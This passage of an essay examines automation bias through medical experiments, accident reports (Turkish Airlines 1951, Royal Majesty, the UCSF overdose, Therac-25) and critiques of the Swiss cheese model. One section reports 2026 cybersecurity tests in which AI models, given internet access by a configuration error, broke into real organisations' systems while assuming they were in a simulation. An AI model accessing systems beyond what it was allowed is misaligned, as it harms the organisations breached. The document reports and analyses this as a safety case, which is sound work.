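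The 40 per cent may also include some influence of the doctor on the assistant. The assistant's only information about the patient came from the conversation, which the doctor steered. A doctor who suspected migraine would ask about flashing lights and nausea, so the assistant would receive mostly symptoms that fit migraine. This influence can remain even when hiding the screen prevents the assistant from influencing the doctor.

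The assistant helped overall. Doctors included the correct diagnosis among their three in 75 per cent of consultations with visible suggestions and 65 per cent of those without. However, one of the three authors is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant, and the doctors in the comparison arm could not look anything up, as they could in a real surgery. The kind of errors the doctors made is more worrying than the number. Without visible suggestions, the doctor's first diagnosis was wrong in 59 consultations, and a hidden suggestion matched 19 of those errors (32 per cent). With visible suggestions, it was wrong in 61 consultations, out of a larger total, and the assistant's suggestion matched 29 of those errors (48 per cent). Doctors who saw suggestions therefore made proportionately fewer errors, but a machine would have appeared to them to have checked close to half of the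 wrong diagnoses that remained.

### When agreement ends the search

In his doctoral thesis, Rosenbacke studied what doctors do when they have already made up their minds and then find that the machine agrees, which none of these experiments shows. Eleven physicians read the records of ten children who had had ear infections and judged whether the infections were likely to recur. They first ranked seven risk factors by importance and gave their own answers. They then saw an AI's answers, and finally the factors that had led to each one, and could change their own answers after each step. This produced 110 judgements at each of the three steps, or 330 in all. Rosenbacke set up the study so that the AI was wrong about four of the ten children, and he asked the physicians to think aloud.

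At the start, the physicians were right in 55 of the 110 judgements. The AI agreed with them in 59 cases, 24 of which were wrong, and no physician changed an answer after seeing the agreement. Disagreement made them reconsider, but it hardly helped them tell good advice from bad. They changed 9 of 31 answers where the AI was right and 6 of 20 where it was wrong, about 30 per cent in each case. The explanations led to more changes, and by the end the physicians had adopted the AI's answer in 18 of the 31 cases where it was right and 10 of the 20 where it was wrong.

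Even the explanations had very little effect once the AI had agreed with a physician's answer. Only one physician, Doctor D, went back to answers that the AI had confirmed. After seeing the explanations, Doctor D decided that the original ranking of the risk factors was mistaken and changed two of those answers, one from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

Rosenbacke states that false confirmation accounted for two-thirds of all errors in the experiment. He counts 29 of the 47 errors at the final step (62 per cent) as false confirmations. Six of the 29 seem to have begun as correct answers, which the physicians gave up when the AI contradicted them. The physicians then agreed with the AI, so these cases joined the false confirmations at the next step. Under the stricter definition, in which the physician makes the mistake first, false confirmation accounts for 23 of the 47 errors,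 or about half, and is still the largest single group.

The AI's agreement may not fully explain why the physicians made zero revisions. They had answered the same questions shortly before, and people who answer a question twice in one sitting usually repeat themselves. Rosenbacke had no comparison group that answered again without the AI. In the melanoma study, where weeks passed between the two diagnoses, doctors changed some of the answers that the AI had confirmed.

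The interviews are better evidence that physicians stopped looking further once the AI agreed with them. When the AI contradicted them, they compared risk factors aloud and tried to work out why it had given weight to breastfeeding or vaccination. When it agreed, Rosenbacke found no such effort in their comments. One physician explained, "I don't change where I'm already correct." This physician had treated the AI's agreement as proof, and so saw nothing left to discuss in the cases where both were wrong.

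In the self-diagnosis experiment described earlier, people likewise often changed their choice when an AI contradicted them and hardly ever when it agreed. Victor Rosenbacke (2026), in *Why Better Information Does Not Ensure Better Decisions*, a bachelor's thesis at Lund University, analysed 4,905 decisions by dermatologists. The dermatologists rarely revised a decision when the AI agreed, whether it was right or wrong, but often did when it disagreed. When he divided them into four groups by performance, no group reliably noticed the errors it shared with the AI. The decisions came from the same three conditions as the melanoma study (no help, an AI's answer, and an answer with an explanation), so the two sets of data may overlap and can't safely be counted as independent confirmation.

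### Pathologists under a timer

The physicians in the ear-infection study had to give a yes-or-no answer, so they could only keep it or reverse it. Many medical judgements are quantities, which a person can adjust a little at a time. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) studied one of these, the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample, which pathologists usually estimate by eye. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells.

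Twenty-eight specialists, 25 of them pathologists, estimated the percentage on 20 images. At least two weeks later they estimated it again on the same images, with a real AI's estimate beside each one. In each round they did half the images under a ten-second countdown, and the image blurred three-quarters of the way through. They could still enter an answer after the countdown ended. After each estimate they rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

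Rosbach and colleagues looked at cases in which the specialist and the AI had erred in the same direction. Each additional percentage point between the specialist's first estimate and the AI's figure was associated with about 0.61 points more between the final estimate and the AI's figure. Specialists could produce this pattern by giving the AI the same weight however far its figure was from theirs. If a pathologist always gives 60 per cent of the weight to her own estimate and 40 per cent to the AI's, she will end 6 points from an AI that was 10 points away, and 18 points from one that was 30 points away. The pattern alone therefore doesn't show that specialists follow an AI that agrees with them and resist one that doesn't.

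Rosbach and colleagues recognised this problem and directly estimated how much the specialist's first estimate and the AI's figure each influenced the final answer. When the two were more than 15 points apart, their weights were about equal (0.47 for the specialist's and 0.43 for the AI's). When they were within 15 points, the AI's figure had much more weight (0.60, compared with 0.25). Confidence was also higher after close agreement (3.87, compared with 3.24). On this evidence, a pathologist who is wrong and sees a similar wrong figure moves towards it and becomes more confident.

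The weights may be unreliable, because it is hard to separate the influence of two figures statistically when they are close together. Rosbach and colleagues also kept cases of close agreement only if the first estimate, the AI's figure and the final estimate all erred in the same direction, but they set no such condition for cases of disagreement. Since the final estimate is what they were trying to explain, using it to select cases could have altered the weights. The higher confidence may partly reflect easier images, on which people and machines would be closer together and more certain.

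Time pressure appeared to weaken the effect of agreement. The figure, 0.61 overall, was 0.65 without the timer and 0.56 with it. The researchers had expected the opposite, because hurried people tend to fall back on what they already believe. The specialists relied on the AI more when they were hurried. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its figure), their average rose from 0.49 to 0.55, a statistically significant difference.

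Rosbach and colleagues suggest that under pressure the specialists accepted the AI's figure whether or not it resembled their own, so that automation bias overtook confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits one's existing belief. The weaker confirmation bias and the greater reliance on the AI may be a single finding. If a pathologist gives more weight to the AI in every case, her final estimates will lie closer to its figures, and the 0.65 will fall even if agreement affects her exactly as before. The fall of 0.09 is about what one would expect from the rise in reliance. Either way, the hurried pathologists were less attached to their own estimates because they relied more on the AI, so the result is not good news about them.

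### When relying on the machine is reasonable

The participants may have acted reasonably despite these results. Somebody who relies on a machine that is usually right will sometimes repeat its errors, just as somebody who trusts a good colleague will. Alberdi and colleagues call this "normative reliance", meaning that it fits a rational way of making decisions. If a tool marks nearly every cancer, an unmarked film is probably healthy, so it makes sense for a reader who knows this to spend more of her limited time on the marked ones. She will miss some of the cancers that the tool misses, but may still find more in total than she would alone.

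The same is true of agreement. Suppose a doctor is right in 80 per cent of cases and a program in 90 per cent, their errors are independent, and there are two possible answers. Both will be right in 72 per cent of cases and both wrong in 2 per cent, so when they agree, the chance that they are wrong is 2 in 74, or one in 37. If a second examination would catch half of these errors, the doctor would have to repeat 74 examinations on average to correct one error, which would be a poor use of her time for a harmless mole.

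The calculation depends heavily on the doctor's and the program's errors being independent. If both are wrong together in 5 per cent of cases instead of 2, with the same individual error rates, one agreement in 16 is wrong, and it would take 32 repeated examinations to correct one error. Doctors who judge a program by its overall accuracy will therefore tend to overestimate how much its agreement is worth. In the ear-infection experiment, 24 of the 59 agreements were wrong, so agreement was worth very little, but a physician who assumed that the AI was as good as a properly tested product would have had no reason to suspect this.

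In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the machine's suggestions were right in 28 of the 40 cases in the second set, so a radiologist who copied them all would have scored 70 per cent. If the published rates apply to that set, the inexperienced radiologists were right about 62 per cent of the time and the very experienced ones about 71 per cent. If so, the inexperienced ones would have done better by copying every suggestion, and their errors do not by themselves prove a bias. But a radiologist who copies the machine is no longer a layer of defence against its errors, even if copying improves her own score.

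Doctors can also rely on a machine too little. In a trial that Sánchez describes, physicians who could consult GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on difficult written cases, those who could not scored 74, and GPT-4 alone scored 92. Sánchez also cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. Some of what people call automation bias may therefore be an ordinary willingness to take advice when unsure.

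The case for bias is strongest where people had better evidence in front of them and did not use it. Skitka's students knew that the other instruments were always right, so the aid's usual accuracy did not justify following it. The Ohio State participants could see data that did not support the prediction. Warning people about the problem may not be enough. In another trial described by Sánchez, all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, yet those given suggestions with deliberate errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those given suggestions without them. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may still have reduced the harm.

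Large trials of real screening suggest that the benefits can outweigh the losses. In the Swedish MASAI trial of more than 105,000 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.0 under the standard two readings. The rate of cancers found between screening rounds was no worse. These totals do not rule out the harm seen in the smaller experiments, because a tool can help most patients while making doctors more likely to miss an unusual cancer. Alberdi and colleagues describe this as a transfer of risk, for example from the average patient to patients of a certain age or ethnic group.

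Nobody yet knows how large either effect is in ordinary work. Most of the experiments had between 10 and 30 experts, and the machines were wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate: in 30 per cent of the later mammograms, 38 per cent of the copilot's consultations and 40 per cent of the ear-infection cases. Such frequent errors could distort the results in either direction. Participants who see a wrong suggestion every few minutes may become suspicious, whereas a radiologist who sees one in fifty has little reason to expect it, and Bainbridge's argument implies that she would be worse at noticing it. But a more accurate machine could still lead to fewer accepted errors. If people accepted 40 per cent of the errors of a machine that was wrong in 30 per cent of cases, they would accept 12 errors per hundred cases. If they accepted 80 per cent of the errors of a machine that was wrong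 in 2 per cent of cases, they would accept only 1.6 per hundred.

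## Accidents in which a human mistake and an automation error lined up

Accident reports show professionals at ordinary work, using machines that had nearly always been right. Investigators can ask how and why each layer failed, though anyone who knows the outcome will find the missed cues more obvious than they were at the time. The reports can't supply the error rates that the experiments lack, because investigators rarely study the flights and voyages on which the same pair of errors did no harm.

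### Turkish Airlines flight 1951: a fault that looked normal

On 25 February 2009, a Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul crashed in a field about 1.5 kilometres short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots. According to the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010), a false height reading made the engines drop to minimum power too early, and the crew did not notice in time how slow the aircraft had become.

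The first officer was flying. He had about 4,000 hours of air force experience, but he was still training on the airline's routes and had never flown to Schiphol. The captain was also his instructor, and a third pilot sat behind them to point out anything they missed.

The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground by timing a radio echo. The autothrottle, which controls engine power, used the left one and would switch to the right one only if the left one reported a fault. During the approach, the left altimeter gave a height of −8 feet but reported no fault. The autopilot was steering with heights from the right altimeter, which worked, so the two systems were using different heights.

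Just before touchdown, the autothrottle normally closes the throttles in a mode called "retard flare". Among other conditions, the mode requires a height below 27 feet and extended flaps, and it can't start while the aircraft is holding an altitude the pilots have selected. The false reading met the height condition, and the crew extended the flaps as part of their normal preparations for landing. But the autopilot was still holding 2,000 feet, so the throttles stayed under normal control.

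Air traffic control then lined the aircraft up with the runway about 5.5 nautical miles out. For an aircraft at 2,000 feet, the controllers' procedures called for at least 6.2 miles, so that it would meet the glide path (the ideal line of descent) from below. This aircraft was already above the glide path, so the crew selected a descent of 1,400 feet a minute to reach it. That was reasonable, but it also removed the last condition keeping the mode from engaging. The throttles closed while the aircraft was still close to 2,000 feet.

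An aircraft that must descend and slow down at the same time needs very little thrust, so the crew had no reason to question the closed throttles. The Dutch Safety Board concluded that the descent from above had masked the fault. Masking means that an automation error goes unnoticed because it looks like what the person's earlier action led them to expect. Unlike false confirmation, it does not require an earlier human mistake, and the pilots were right to expect low thrust. But a working autothrottle would have opened the throttles again once the aircraft had slowed to the selected speed, whereas in this mode it would hold them closed until after landing. At first, the main sign of the fault was a label at the top of the pilots' displays, which read "RETARD" instead of the code for speed control.

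The autopilot also masked the fault by working properly. As the speed fell, it raised the nose to keep the aircraft on the glide path. A pilot who checked only the glide path would have found nothing wrong.

Masking explains why nobody questioned the closed throttles at first, but not the whole accident. The aircraft reached the glide path at 10:24:46, at 169 knots, faster than the crew wanted. They then extended the flaps fully and selected 144 knots, so a falling speed probably looked normal for another half-minute. At 10:25:23, the speed dropped below 144 knots, and from then on closed throttles were plainly wrong. Twenty-four seconds later, at about 460 feet, the control columns began to shake, warning the pilots that the wings were about to lose lift. During those 24 seconds, the captain was reading out the landing checklist, the first officer was answering, and the third pilot was telling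 the cabin crew to prepare for landing. At 126 knots, the frame around the speed reading changed colour and started to flash, but nobody reacted.

The crew's mistake began earlier, when they called out 1,000 feet with the checklist unfinished and carried on. In poor visibility, the airline required its pilots to abandon a landing if they had not finished preparing for it by that height. The captain was also teaching, and the short approach had given the crew extra work and less time. It also made the closed throttles look normal at first, and it kept the pilots busy once the throttles no longer looked normal. In Reason's drawing, the masked fault and the unwatched speed would be holes in separate slices, but the short approach had helped to open both.

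The crew could still have saved the aircraft when the warning came. The first officer pushed the throttles a little over halfway forward, but the captain took over the controls, and the autothrottle, which was still on, pulled the throttles back. One of the pilots switched it off three seconds after the warning began, but nobody pushed the throttles fully forward until six seconds after that. By then the aircraft had stalled and was about 350 feet above the ground. The first officer had recently practised this recovery for his licence to fly the 737. European rules did not require experienced captains to practise it again, because the authorities apparently considered such a situation unlikely.

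### What the pilots and the manufacturer knew

The crew had noticed the altimeter fault. The captain's display showed −8 feet while the first officer's showed the true height, and false landing gear warnings had sounded repeatedly. Seconds after the throttles closed, the third pilot said that they had a radio altimeter failure, and the captain agreed. They did not know that the autothrottle depended on that altimeter, because neither their manuals nor their training explained it. The Dutch Safety Board says that they could not have known that the autothrottle was using the false height. That is a fair conclusion about the cause, but the crew could have seen the effect on the speed indicator without understanding the autothrottle.

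Boeing knew that the throttles of two of its 737s had closed early in the same way in 2003, at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. Its safety review board discussed both cases in 2004, after statistical analysis and simulator tests, and decided that they were not a safety problem. The board considered the fault very unlikely below 500 feet and thought that pilots would have enough warnings to intervene. That reasoning is sound only if pilots are about as likely to notice the fault on an awkward approach as on an easy one. At Schiphol, the awkward approach hid the fault and took up the crew's attention, so the fault and the crew's failure to notice it were not independent.

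Few pilots reported the problem. The aircraft's own data showed 148 false heights in 1,143 flights over ten months, including two recent flights on which the throttles had closed early. The crews of those two flights wrote nothing in the technical log, because the fault had not recurred on the way home or could not be reproduced on the ground. Boeing estimated that in 2008 altimeters on this generation of 737s gave false heights without a failure warning 456 times, but for that year it had only 15 reports of altimeter errors that affected the automatic flight system. From 2006, new aircraft had software meant to block the mode if the two altimeters disagreed by more than 20 feet. About 1,200 older aircraft, including this one, could not use the software, and later tests showed that it did not always work.

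The Dutch Safety Board called the combination of factors unique, although each of them occurs somewhere every day. Two of them were certainly common. This aircraft had roughly one false height reading for every eight flights, and controllers brought in more than half of the aircraft landing on that runway by a similarly short route. If the two were independent, they would have coincided on about one landing in 15. Dangerous coincidences must have been much rarer, since some of the false heights were too high to close the throttles and others presumably occurred at other stages of the flight. Still, an airline that flew regularly to Schiphol could expect the fault and the approach that hid it to coincide sooner or later. This flight was unusual because three pilots then looked away from the speed at the same moment.

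### Royal Majesty: one position, checked against itself

On the evening of 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty, bound from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran onto a shoal ten miles east of Nantucket Island. Its officers thought the ship was about 17 miles from there, in the shipping lanes. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) attributes the grounding to the officers' excessive reliance on automation, poor training by the cruise line, the design of the bridge equipment, and the second officer's failure to act on several cues.

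About 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda, the cable to its GPS receiver's antenna came loose. Without a satellite signal, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. The estimate did not allow for wind and current, which pushed the ship west-southwest at an average of about half a knot. The drift was too slow for anyone on the bridge to feel, but over 33 hours it added up to 17 miles.

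The receiver signaled the change with a one-second chirp, like a wristwatch alarm, and then showed the letters "DR" and "SOL" on a screen three inches high. All the officers knew what the letters meant, and they read positions from that screen every hour, but none noticed the letters until after the grounding. The receiver also had a connection for an external alarm, which nobody had used.

The autopilot should have caught the error too. It kept its own dead-reckoning estimate and sounded a loud alarm if that estimate differed from the receiver's position by more than 200 metres. This was a good check when the receiver was using satellites, but now the receiver was also dead reckoning from the same compass and speed log, so the two positions drifted off course together and the alarm did not sound. The receiver's data included a code marking them as invalid, but the autopilot's program did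 not read it. The autopilot's designers had assumed that a device identifying itself as GPS would send only satellite positions, while the receiver's designers, who worked for another manufacturer, had assumed that the code was warning enough.

On earlier voyages, interference had sometimes disturbed the satellite signal for a few minutes. When this happened, the alarm usually sounded and the ship's position jumped about on the radar map. The officers had come to treat a quiet alarm and a steady map as evidence that the receiver was working, so the silence misled them. The NTSB borrows the term "primary/backup inversion" for this habit of relying on the backup warning and no longer looking at the primary one, which here was the letters on the screen.

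### Two buoys and a false report

The captain did seek evidence from outside the ship, as he wanted to know when his officers saw the BA buoy, which marks the entrance to the shipping lanes. At about 18:45, the chief officer found an object on the radar at the time, distance and bearing at which he expected the buoy. The object passed 1.5 miles away at 19:20, but glare from the setting sun prevented him from identifying it by eye. He told the captain that they had passed the buoy and detected it on radar, but did not mention that he had never seen it.

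The buoy was probably AR, which marks a wreck 15 miles west-southwest of BA. The wind and sea had pushed the ship nearly the same distance in almost the same direction, so AR appeared where the map showed BA. The human mistake and the automation error lined up at this point, which the NTSB considers probably a coincidence. The chief officer had some reason to trust the map, because an object in the expected place is evidence that a map is correct. His mistake was not seeking further confirmation, which he later said the displays had made unnecessary. He had therefore used the map to identify the buoy, and the captain then took the buoy as proof that the map was right.

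The second officer, who took over at 20:00, had a better chance to find the error, because no buoy appeared where the next one, BB, should have been. When the captain asked about it, he said that he had seen it. He later admitted that he had not, explaining that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had failed to pick up the buoy. He had reported seeing what the GPS led him to expect. The missing buoy was the best evidence so far that the position was wrong, but his answer gave the captain a false reason to believe it was right.

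When the captain visited the bridge at about 22:00, he therefore had five reasons to think that the ship was on course. The hourly positions on the paper chart followed the planned route, and so did the radar map. His officers had reported both buoys, and no alarm had sounded. But all five depended on the same receiver. The officers had copied the chart positions from its screen, the map used its data, and the alarm compared its position with an estimate made from the same compass and speed log that the receiver was using. One officer had used the receiver's position to identify the first buoy, and the other had relied on it to explain away not seeing the second. The bridge appeared to have several layers of defence against a wrong position, but they gave almost no protection against this fault because no one was using the independent sources available.

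One of those sources was Loran-C, a land-based radio navigation system, and the ship's set gave the correct position after the grounding. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two systems at 17:00 and 18:00 and found their positions about a mile apart. That is hard to believe, because at the average rate of drift the satellite receiver must already have been off by more than ten miles. The NTSB concluded that nobody had been deliberately comparing the two systems.

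The water depth could also have warned the officers. The ship had a shallow-water alarm, which they normally set to sound when there were three metres of water below the keel. Somebody had left it at zero, the setting for harbours, where it would otherwise sound constantly. At the usual setting it might have given up to 40 minutes' warning. The lookouts reported a yellow light, then high red lights, which were on radio masts on Nantucket, and finally blue and white water ahead. The second officer acknowledged each report and did nothing. He had the radar on its 6-mile range, and the 12-mile range would have shown the island.

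The accident had causes beyond this one man's carelessness, although his false report was worse than a slip. He had joined the ship only on 1 May, and his training on the bridge equipment had consisted of three weeks with colleagues, without a course or a test. Before he came on watch, the navigator and the chief officer had already missed the error, and the captain, who had 32 years at sea, did not catch it either. The equipment's manual warned that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly, and it suggested automating the supervision too as a remedy.

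### Thirty-eight and a half tablets

In July 2013, 16-year-old Pablo Garcia went into a children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), for a routine bowel examination. *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (The Hospitalist, 2016) recounts that he was supposed to take a single dose of Septra, a common antibiotic, that evening but received 38½ tablets. Robert Wachter, a senior doctor at the hospital, made the case the centre of his book *The Digital Doctor*. In a 2015 interview with UCSF, he stressed that the error happened in a completely computerised hospital and that the correct dose was one tablet.

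The accident began when the doctor mistakenly entered a total dose in milligrams on an order screen set to milligrams per kilogram of body weight, so the program multiplied her figure by the boy's weight. The calculation was correct for what she had entered, as it was for the wrong margins in the radiotherapy study.

The computer system produced alerts that conflicted with the staff's decisions, but the staff did not change course. The summary of Wachter's articles quoted in MetaFilter's *The Overdose* (2015) attributes this to alerts being so common that doctors and pharmacists had learned to ignore them.

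From then on, the machines processed the mistaken order as if it were correct. It went to a dispensing robot, which the hospital had installed in 2010 for $7 million. The hospital's chief executive had welcomed the robot as a first step towards eliminating human error. The robot packed the 38½ tablets as one dose. The technology blog Rough Type argues that a pharmacist or technician packing them by hand would almost certainly have noticed. That seems likely, though nobody can test it. If the blog is right, the hospital had removed a layer of defence without realising it, because people thought of packing tablets as work and not as a check.

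On the ward, the nurse scanned the bar codes, and the scan confirmed the dose. A bar-code check compares the package with the order, so it can catch the wrong drug or the wrong patient, but it will always pass a package that matches a wrong order. The nurse wanted to know whether the amount was sensible for the boy, but the scanner could check only whether it was the amount ordered. The screen did not distinguish between the two, so a nurse could easily take a match as confirmation that the amount was sensible. This false confirmation came at the last check before the boy took the tablets.

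The number of tablets could have warned the nurse, since they filled half a cup and she had to unwrap them one at a time. WGBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) reports that she later told Wachter she had thought the boy was a good kid to take them all. She had noticed the quantity, but her explanation for it gave her no reason to question the order. About six hours later, when the boy was already ill, another doctor looked through his medications and noticed the number at once, according to a passage from Wachter reproduced by Isegoria. The city's poison control centre had never heard of such a large accidental overdose of any antibiotic. The boy had a severe seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

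Wachter interpreted the case through Reason's model, arguing in an extract on Longreads that shrinking the holes or adding overlapping layers generally does more good than trying to eliminate human error. For this accident, shrinking the holes looks better than adding layers. The robot and the scanner both relied on the order being correct, so neither could protect against a wrong dose in it, and a third machine of the same kind would have passed the order too. The alert program compared the order with the usual dose, so the hospital needed its staff to pay attention to those alerts.

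### When correcting the mistake sets off the fault

Correcting the slip on the order screen at San Francisco could have prevented the overdose, but at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, in 1986, the operator's correction of her own slip triggered the machine's error. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses from a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine between June 1985 and January 1987. Two of them happened at Tyler, where the machine had treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first serious accident.

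On 21 March 1986, the operator was entering the settings for a man due to receive 180 rad. Computing Cases' *Accident Accounts* reports that she made a typing mistake, moved the cursor back up to correct it, and started the treatment. The machine soon stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", but by then the patient had received a massive overdose. On 11 April, the same operator saw the same message while treating a second patient, who died three weeks later. The hospital's physicist then repeated her steps and, according to SEBoK's *Medical Radiation*, found that the fault depended on how quickly she edited the entries.

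BTW Media explains that if the operator corrected the prescription fast enough, the screen could show the correction while the machine was still set up differently. Rereading the screen would have reassured her, because her entry was now correct. Experience probably made this mismatch more likely, because experienced operators type faster. After the first accident, the manufacturer's engineer told the hospital that the machine could not give an overdose. Earlier models had protective circuits that did not depend on the software, and such a circuit could have stopped the beam whatever the screen showed.

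### A test environment with a way out

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes more recent incidents in which a machine acted on a human set-up error. The company, which develops the Claude language models, had been testing how well they could break into computers. In three of these tests, run in or through an outside partner's test environment, a model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

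The human mistake was a configuration error that left the models with internet access, according to bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026). The models' instructions described a fictional scenario in which they had to find a piece of information hidden on another machine. According to the company's account, as summarised in Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, all three models wrongly assumed they were still inside a simulation. They behaved differently from one another once there was evidence that the systems were real.

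This resembles masking with the roles reversed. A real system looked much like part of the exercise, so the model treated it that way. The two errors were not independent, because the people who set up the tests and the models that took them both relied on the false premise that the environment was closed. A person who knew about the open connection could have stopped the test, and a model that stopped at signs of a real system could have limited the harm.

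The earliest incident dated from April, but the company did not start reviewing the test records until 23 July, after OpenAI had disclosed a similar event. It had found all three incidents by the next day. The evidence had apparently been in the records for about three months without anyone looking for it. These details come from the company whose models and tests were at fault, so they deserve more caution than the findings of an outside investigator such as the NTSB.

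### How the errors came together

Chance mattered most on the Royal Majesty, where a wreck buoy happened to lie in the direction of the drift, and it also contributed at Schiphol. In the other three cases, the person's action led directly to the machine's error, so a safety analyst could not have learned anything useful about the risk by multiplying two separate error rates.

| Case | Human mistake | Automation error | Latent conditions | How the two lined up | Cue that could have exposed them |
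|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish Airlines 1951, 2009 | Continuing an unprepared landing and not watching the speed | Autothrottle closed the throttles early because of a false height | Known altimeter faults, few reports, no explanation in the pilots' manuals | A descent from above made low thrust look normal, then the late checklist took the crew's attention | Falling airspeed; the "RETARD" label |
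| Royal Majesty, 1995 | Taking one buoy for another and falsely reporting a second | Receiver switched to dead reckoning, and the position alarm stayed silent | Exposed cable, mismatched equipment, little training | Drift brought the ship to a similar buoy at the expected time and place | Loran-C position; the missing buoy; water depth |
| San Francisco overdose, 2013 | Entering the dose in the wrong unit and passing over alerts | Robot and bar-code check accepted the wrong order | Too many alerts; later checks that relied on the order | The scan confirmed a package that matched the wrong order | Half a cup of tablets for one dose |
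| Therac-25 at Tyler, 1986 | A typing slip, which the operator corrected | Machine's set-up did not match the corrected screen | Software fault; no separate protective circuit | A quick correction triggered the fault | "Malfunction 54", though its meaning was unclear |
| Anthropic's tests, 2026 | Leaving internet access open in a test | Models treated real systems as part of the exercise | Reliance on a closed test environment; late review of records | The fictional scenario made real targets look like test targets | Signs that the systems were real; the test records |

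## What the model explains and what it leaves out

All five of these accidents fit Reason's model once somebody has decided what counts as a slice and what counts as a hole, but so would almost any accident. Reason acknowledged this in 2006, when he reassessed the model in a note for the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol with Jean Paries and Erik Hollnagel, who is one of the model's best-known critics. In a passage quoted by Larouzee and Le Coze, the three conceded that the model is "irrefutable by standard scientific methods", because no experiment could give grounds to reject it. They added that nobody intended it as a scientific model of that kind.

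People who use the model nevertheless rely on four claims that are specific enough to dispute:

- An accident in a well-defended system needs several failures.
- The failures lie in separate layers.
- The failures line up by chance.
- Tracing the failures back to the organisation explains the accident.

Reason held some of these views himself, and readers have inferred others from the drawing. All four are harder to defend when one layer is a person, the next is a machine, and each can influence the other.

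### What safety professionals see in the drawing

The Swiss cheese picture is vague, and people can't argue about the model's claims if they read the picture differently. Thomas Perneger of the University of Geneva tested how people read it in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*. He showed the BMJ drawing, without its labels, to people at a health care quality conference in 2004 and to visitors to related websites, and asked which statements about it they agreed with. He analysed the answers of the 85 people who said they knew the model quite well or very well.

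| Statement | Fits the model? | Share who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| A slice is a barrier that protects patients from harm | Yes | 72% |
| A slice is a health care professional | Sometimes | 16% |
| A hole is a weakness in defences against error | Yes | 64% |
| A hole is an unsafe act | Yes | 20% |
| An active error appears as one of the holes | Yes | 31% |
| Plugging a hole makes the system safer | Yes | 89% |
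| Adding a slice makes the system safer | Yes | 32% |

Respondents scored 15.3 out of 23 on average, compared with 11.5 for guessing. This score overstates their understanding, because leaving a wrong statement unticked counted as a correct answer, so a person who ticked nothing would have scored 12. Respondents ticked fewer than half of the statements that fit the model. Those who said they knew the model very well did no better than those who said they knew it quite well.

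Perneger wrote the answer key, and some answers he counted as wrong would have been right for an earlier version of the model. The 1990 drawing, for example, showed unsafe acts as a separate plane. The respondents were volunteers, and nobody had validated the questionnaire. But these limitations probably don't explain all of the disagreement about something as basic as where an error belongs in the drawing.

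The row about professionals matters most for a human-machine pair. Perneger left it out of the scores because other experts had told him that a professional can count as a barrier if her main job is to prevent errors or harm. Only 14 of the 85 agreed that a slice could be a person. Suppose two investigators draw an accident in which a doctor and a program made the same wrong diagnosis. One draws two slices, each with a hole. The other treats the doctor's mistake as the hazard and draws only the program as a slice, with a hole that let the mistake through. The second investigator then has no coincidence to explain, and so no reason to ask whether the two errors were connected.

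Larouzee and Le Coze reply that the model succeeded because of this flexibility, which gives people from different professions a picture they can discuss. About nine in ten of Perneger's respondents found it quite or very useful. This is a good defence of using the drawing to start a conversation, but the drawing doesn't help much when investigators have to agree on which layers failed.

### Does an accident need several failures?

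In *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, the Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins (2023) describes each failed barrier as a "but-for" cause, meaning that the accident would not have happened without that failure. Like Reason, he holds that no single failure is enough to cause an accident, which is why major accidents are rare in well-defended systems. The infusion pump example fits this well, since either layer alone could have stopped the overdose.

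The Swiss cheese model fits less well when the machine only gives advice. A pump that cannot run above a safe rate prevents an overdose whatever the nurse believes, but a program that correctly answers "melanoma" prevents a missed diagnosis only if the doctor accepts the answer. In the melanoma study, the AI confirmed a doctor's wrong diagnosis in 150 cases, and 131 of them ended in error. If the AI had been right in those 150 cases, and the doctors had rejected its advice as often as they did when it correctly disagreed with them, about 67 would still have ended in error. So roughly half of the 131 errors would have happened without the AI's mistake. The true share may be higher, because the lesions that misled both the doctor and the AI were probably harder to diagnose than the rest.

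Sometimes a single failure is enough to cause an accident, as when a laboratory swaps two patients' samples and misleads both the doctor and the program. Such cases make it hard to test the model's claim that accidents in well-defended systems require several failures. A defender of the model can say, correctly, that the system was not well defended against a swapped sample, but somebody can say the same kind of thing after any accident with a single cause.

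A more radical objection is that an accident can happen without any component failing. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about artificial intelligence (AUC, or area under the curve, is a common measure of a model's performance). One of its examples is a program that US health care providers used to choose patients for extra care. The developers used past spending on patients as a proxy for how ill they were. Black patients spend less than others with equivalent conditions because of inequalities in American society, so the program underestimated their needs. It could have predicted spending perfectly and still made this error. A nurse who judged need by how often patients had been to hospital might well have underestimated the needs of the same people.

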